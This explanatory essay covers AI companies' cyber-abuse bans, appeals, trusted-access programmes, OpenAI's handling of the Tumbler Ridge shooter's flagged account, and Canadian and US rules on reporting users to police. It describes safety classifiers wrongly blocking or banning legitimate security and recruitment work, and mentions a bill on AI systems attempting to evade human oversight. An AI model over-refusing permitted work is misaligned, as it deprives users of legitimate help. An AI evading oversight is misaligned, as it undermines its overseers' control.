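OpenAI restricted some users of GPT-5.3-Codex before it had built a way to tell them. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), OpenAI announced automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity and warned that they might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. It gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone patching a system or someone about to attack it.

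In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused OpenAI of taking the model away through "false triggers about cybersecurity". Another found the model about three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that launch-day demand was the cause. Nothing suggests that rerouting caused the slowness, but a user who had been rerouted might have made the same guess.

Users who suspected the real cause could regain the model by proving their identity on a verification page, but without a notice they first had to find out that the page existed. An attacker who regularly tested the model would have been more likely to notice the switch than a programmer who used it for ordinary work. The lack of notices therefore hurt honest users, and it seems unlikely to have been a deliberate defence, since OpenAI said it planned to add notices.

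### What a banned user can argue with

Anthropic and OpenAI publish general reasons for banning accounts. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and opening an account from an unsupported location. OpenAI's longer list also covers hacked accounts, ignored warnings and failed identity checks. Even a general reason is useful, because someone whose account was hacked needs a different remedy from someone who wrote malware.

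The two companies handle appeals a little differently:

- **Anthropic:** The user logs in to the banned account and fills in a form. They can usually export their data as well, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. If the company has paused a whole organisation, a member can ask for a review of that decision.
- **OpenAI:** The user follows a link in the email that announced the ban, or fills in a general form if they can't open the email. Those who never received an email can contact support by chat.

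The data export may help users appeal a ban, because they can reread their conversations and quote the context. They can also try to work out what triggered the ban, but they would be guessing and could be wrong.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user tanwe says they recruit security staff and had pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to sort them for jobs testing clients' defences. The CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development" because they described work the candidates had done with permission. OpenAI banned the account for "Cyber Abuse", rejected an appeal and said it would consider no further appeals. An OpenAI employee replied to the post and moved the case to a private support ticket, so its outcome isn't public.

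This is only tanwe's account. Other users had quoted the same sentence from their rejections, so tanwe believed that no human had read the appeal, but human reviewers use templates too. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". tanwe also refers to a wave of similar bans, but forum complaints can't show how many bans are wrong. Neither company's appeals page gives the share of appeals that succeed, which would be better evidence.

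Even if the ban was right, the label gave tanwe little to answer. The whole defence rests on a guess that the CVs triggered the ban. If the reason was something else, such as another person using the account, the appeal addressed the wrong accusation. A sentence saying "the account submitted text about attack tools on these dates" would have shown whether the guess was right. It would also have given an attacker some information, but an attacker OpenAI had already banned would need another account to use it.

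Anthropic warns users when it thinks their prompts break its policy, and lets them object by email. It may warn developers about their customers' requests, because it bases the warnings on everything that passes through the developer's account. OpenAI warns users about some violations but aims to revoke access immediately for offences it considers bannable. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Immediate bans make probing harder but increase the harm to users from mistakes.

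### Who can get past the blocks?

Trusted access programmes are for people whose harmless work falls within the rules. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels: Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals can apply for | Blue, with a paid plan | Defense Access, with a paid plan |
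| Security requirement for individuals | A physical security key | Login methods that resist phishing, by 15 December 2026 |
| Higher levels | Separate approval for Red | Organisations only |
| Who may be left out | Under-18s, people in some regions, anyone who fails the identity check | Organisations that don't mainly do defensive work, or that Anthropic can't verify |

Honest users may have to do a lot to meet these requirements and avoid false positives. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey (a digital login credential) stored on a phone, and tells applicants to check that their physical key has current certification. A person who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. A professional who uses the model daily may accept that risk, but a hobbyist who gets blocked twice a month is more likely to give up.

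Some of Anthropic's published reasons for turning organisations away don't depend on what the applicant has done. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government. A legitimate company could therefore be turned away because of where it operates or who its customers are, and an appeal could not easily correct either.

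Approval doesn't remove every block. OpenAI still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which requires Red. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, and the company can narrow or withdraw access. Members also need Anthropic's approval to use the looser safeguards in work for their customers.

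These programmes can make refusals more confusing. A Daybreak user may have to turn on a setting for the project and again for each request, and requests without it get the standard safeguards. OpenAI warns that an ordinary answer from its model GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. When a request fails, an approved user has to work out whether the classifier made a mistake, the rules still forbid the request, or the setting was off. A company could safely say in the refusal that the setting was off, because knowing this doesn't help an attacker.

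OpenAI says even less about failed identity checks than about blocked requests. If an applicant remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding some of these details makes forgery harder, but the checks have also gone wrong. OpenAI admitted a technical error in its Daybreak Blue verification, removed access from the affected accounts and apologised. Those users have to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

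The ordinary safeguards may also block people whose work only touches on security, and these people may not qualify for an exception. tanwe's CVs mention exploits, but a recruitment business isn't obviously the kind of defender these programmes are for. Anthropic lets every user do secure code review and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so many programmers don't need to apply for an exception. The recruiter would need a classifier that can tell a description of past work from a request for help.

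### The account that OpenAI banned but didn't report

In June 2025, months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's ChatGPT conversations multiple times, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company concluded that there was no credible, imminent threat, and it banned the account but did not contact the police.

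In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told the police about the account only after the killings. The delay didn't break Canadian law, which allowed an earlier report but didn't require one, and Van Dort argues that it wouldn't have broken American law either.

OpenAI published a fuller account of its policy on 28 April. Trained staff examine flagged conversations, and a smaller number are investigated further. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may not state the target, means and timing of an attack.

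The published threshold is close to the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, so it doesn't show that the company would report a similar account now. Any improvement would have to come from how reviewers judge the evidence, which outsiders can't easily assess, even for the case that led to the policy. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

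OpenAI's April policy doesn't mention whether the company tells users when it refers them to the police. It describes most bans, including bans for violence, as a matter between the company and the user, so a banned user can't infer from the ban that the police know. But the ban shows them that OpenAI has noticed, and they may delete evidence or move to another service. A bank in Australia that has received a keep open notice avoids alerting the suspect by continuing to serve them. An AI company has less freedom to do this, because it might help the suspect plan an attack while the police watch.

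### May a company tell the user about the police?

Under Canada's privacy law, what a company must tell someone it has reported depends on why it made the report. The Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) allows a company to disclose someone's data without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose data it disclosed, in writing and "without delay". This makes sense when an employer gives a hospital the medical details of an unconscious worker, but much less when the person reported is planning a shooting, and the wording has no exception for that case.

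The act doesn't require the company to tell the user if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. The company may then report to the authorities on its own initiative. If it relies only on the emergency, it has to write to the person it reported.

A user can still ask whether the company has passed on their data. If the company made the report because of a suspected crime, it must notify the authority that received it and wait up to 30 days for an objection. The authority may object if an answer could harm law enforcement. If it does, the company must refuse to answer and can't reveal the objection. It also has to tell the Privacy Commissioner, an independent body, about the refusal.

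Canada's separate law on child abuse material has a secrecy rule similar to Australia's new tipping-off offence. The Government of Canada's *An Act respecting the mandatory reporting of Internet child pornography* (2011) requires internet services to report such material. It forbids them to disclose a report if this "could prejudice a criminal investigation", whether or not one has begun. A company that knowingly breaks this rule can be fined up to $10,000 for a first offence. In 2026 Parliament passed amendments that would extend the definition of an internet service to all content hosting, whoever created the content. They might cover an AI company that stores generated images, but were not yet in force at the end of September.

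The American equivalent, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires a provider that learns of child abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center, a nonprofit clearinghouse, forwards the report to the police. Van Dort explains that the report includes the complete communication and details that identify the user, and that fines for failing to report can reach $850,000. Providers don't have to search for the material. Van Dort mentions no rule requiring or forbidding them to tell the user.

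American lawmakers copying this model have proposed explicit secrecy rules. A 2023 bill on online drug sales would have barred providers from telling users that their data was being preserved unless the provider notified the Drug Enforcement Administration first, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF (2023)). This would have given the agency time to act before the user found out.

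### Canada's proposed rules for chatbots

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots but treat them differently on police reports. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, a critical blog commentary, quotes the clauses. A social media service would have to tell users when someone flags their post and what the service did in response, but it "must not notify a user of any report" it makes to the police about the post. The ban applies even if telling the user would not prejudice an investigation, and it has no time limit, so it is closer to the American rule for banks than to Australia's.

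The chatbot clauses that Freezenet quotes contain no such ban, probably because they don't require the company to tell a user what it did about a flagged conversation, so there is no explanation that could reveal a police report. A chatbot company that reported an emergency under the privacy law would apparently still have to inform the user.

| Canadian rule | Must the company report? | Can it tell the user? |
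|---|---|---|
| Privacy law, emergency | No | It must, without delay |
| Privacy law, suspected crime | No | It may, but the authorities can block an answer to a request |
| Child abuse material | Yes | Not if this could prejudice an investigation |
| Bill C-34, social media | No | Not when explaining what it did about a post |
| Bill C-34, chatbots | No | The clauses quoted contain no ban |

The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. The interruption would show the user that the system had detected the statement, but not whether the company had reported them, because everyone who expresses such an intention would get the same message. AUSTRAC recommends that banks use standard scripts for the same reason.

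Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to report anyone to the police. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when they should, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Social media services would have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police and the number of reports they made. Freezenet found that the bill's chatbot section largely repeats these requirements. The published information would leave out the circumstances of each report and anything else that could prejudice an investigation.

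Freezenet objects that secret reports would let a future government silence its critics without the public noticing. The published totals would partly guard against this, because people could see a sudden rise in reports even if the names stayed secret. They wouldn't help a user who was wrongly reported.

None of this is likely to take effect soon. The law firm briefing *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (DLA Piper, 2026) says the rules could take years even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, because so many details depend on later regulations. Cheng reported for Reuters that academics and legal experts also expected a long wait and saw loopholes. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code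 change* (2026).

### Should AI companies have to report users, as banks do?

Van Dort thinks American law should require companies to send content that their systems flag as a serious threat to a tipline, where independent experts would decide what to pass to the police. Companies would then not have to make a decision when they have little training for it and a strong interest in the outcome. Every company would also have the same threshold. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has supported a consistent national threshold for the same kind of case, 620 CKRM reported.

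A clear duty to report could also protect companies. OpenAI faces a lawsuit for not reporting a user, and another company might face one for reporting someone who turned out to be harmless. Banks that report in good faith have legal protection, as do internet services that report child abuse material in Canada. Van Dort adds that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell the authorities about serious threats to life or safety. That rule, like the act's duty to give reasons, was written for services that host users' content, so it is unclear whether it applies to an AI assistant.

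The main argument against a duty to report is that it would produce too many reports. Suppose a company has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. Its classifier catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Staff review the flags. Suppose that when the company decides what to report, they dismiss 99% of the harmless cases but also 2 of the 9 real ones. Suppose that when the law punishes missed reports, they are more cautious and dismiss only half of the harmless cases.

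| | Company decides | Strict legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people reported | 7 | 9 |
| Harmless people reported | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but banks already have the same incentive to report doubtful cases. Reporting two more attackers could save many lives, if the police could find them among the 5,000 other people reported. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She told paNOW she still thought Canada could legislate, but the law would have to be narrow.

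A duty to report can produce a very large number of reports. The American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material received more than 32 million in 2022, according to Tech Policy Press. Threats would be harder to sort, because companies can match some abuse images against a database of known ones, while an apparent threat may be a joke, part of a novel or something written in anger. A tipline with good experts could keep most harmless cases from the police, but it would still receive users' private conversations.

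A wrong report about violence can also do more immediate damage than one about money. HSBC's report delayed Jayesh Shah's payments, whereas a report of a planned shooting may bring armed police to someone's home. Van Dort notes OpenAI's concern about this and accepts that an unexpected police visit can escalate into serious harm. Expert screening would reduce but not eliminate that risk.

People who fear a police report might also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, and then nobody could direct them to help. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by Neilson, argues that companies would protect themselves at the expense of users' privacy and freedom of expression. Neilson's organisation is campaigning against the bill. C-34 contains no duty to report, but the argument applies more strongly to a law that had one.

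A law could require AI companies to report users without imposing the lasting secrecy required of banks, which suits investigations that take months. When an attack is imminent, the police may need to act within hours, and the user will usually learn of the report when the police arrive. Telling the user before then could be disastrous. But if the police have already visited and found nothing, the report is no longer secret, and an innocent user would need to know what the company sent to correct it.

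The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would require AI companies to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous behaviour by their own systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. It would not require them to report a user like the one in Tumbler Ridge.
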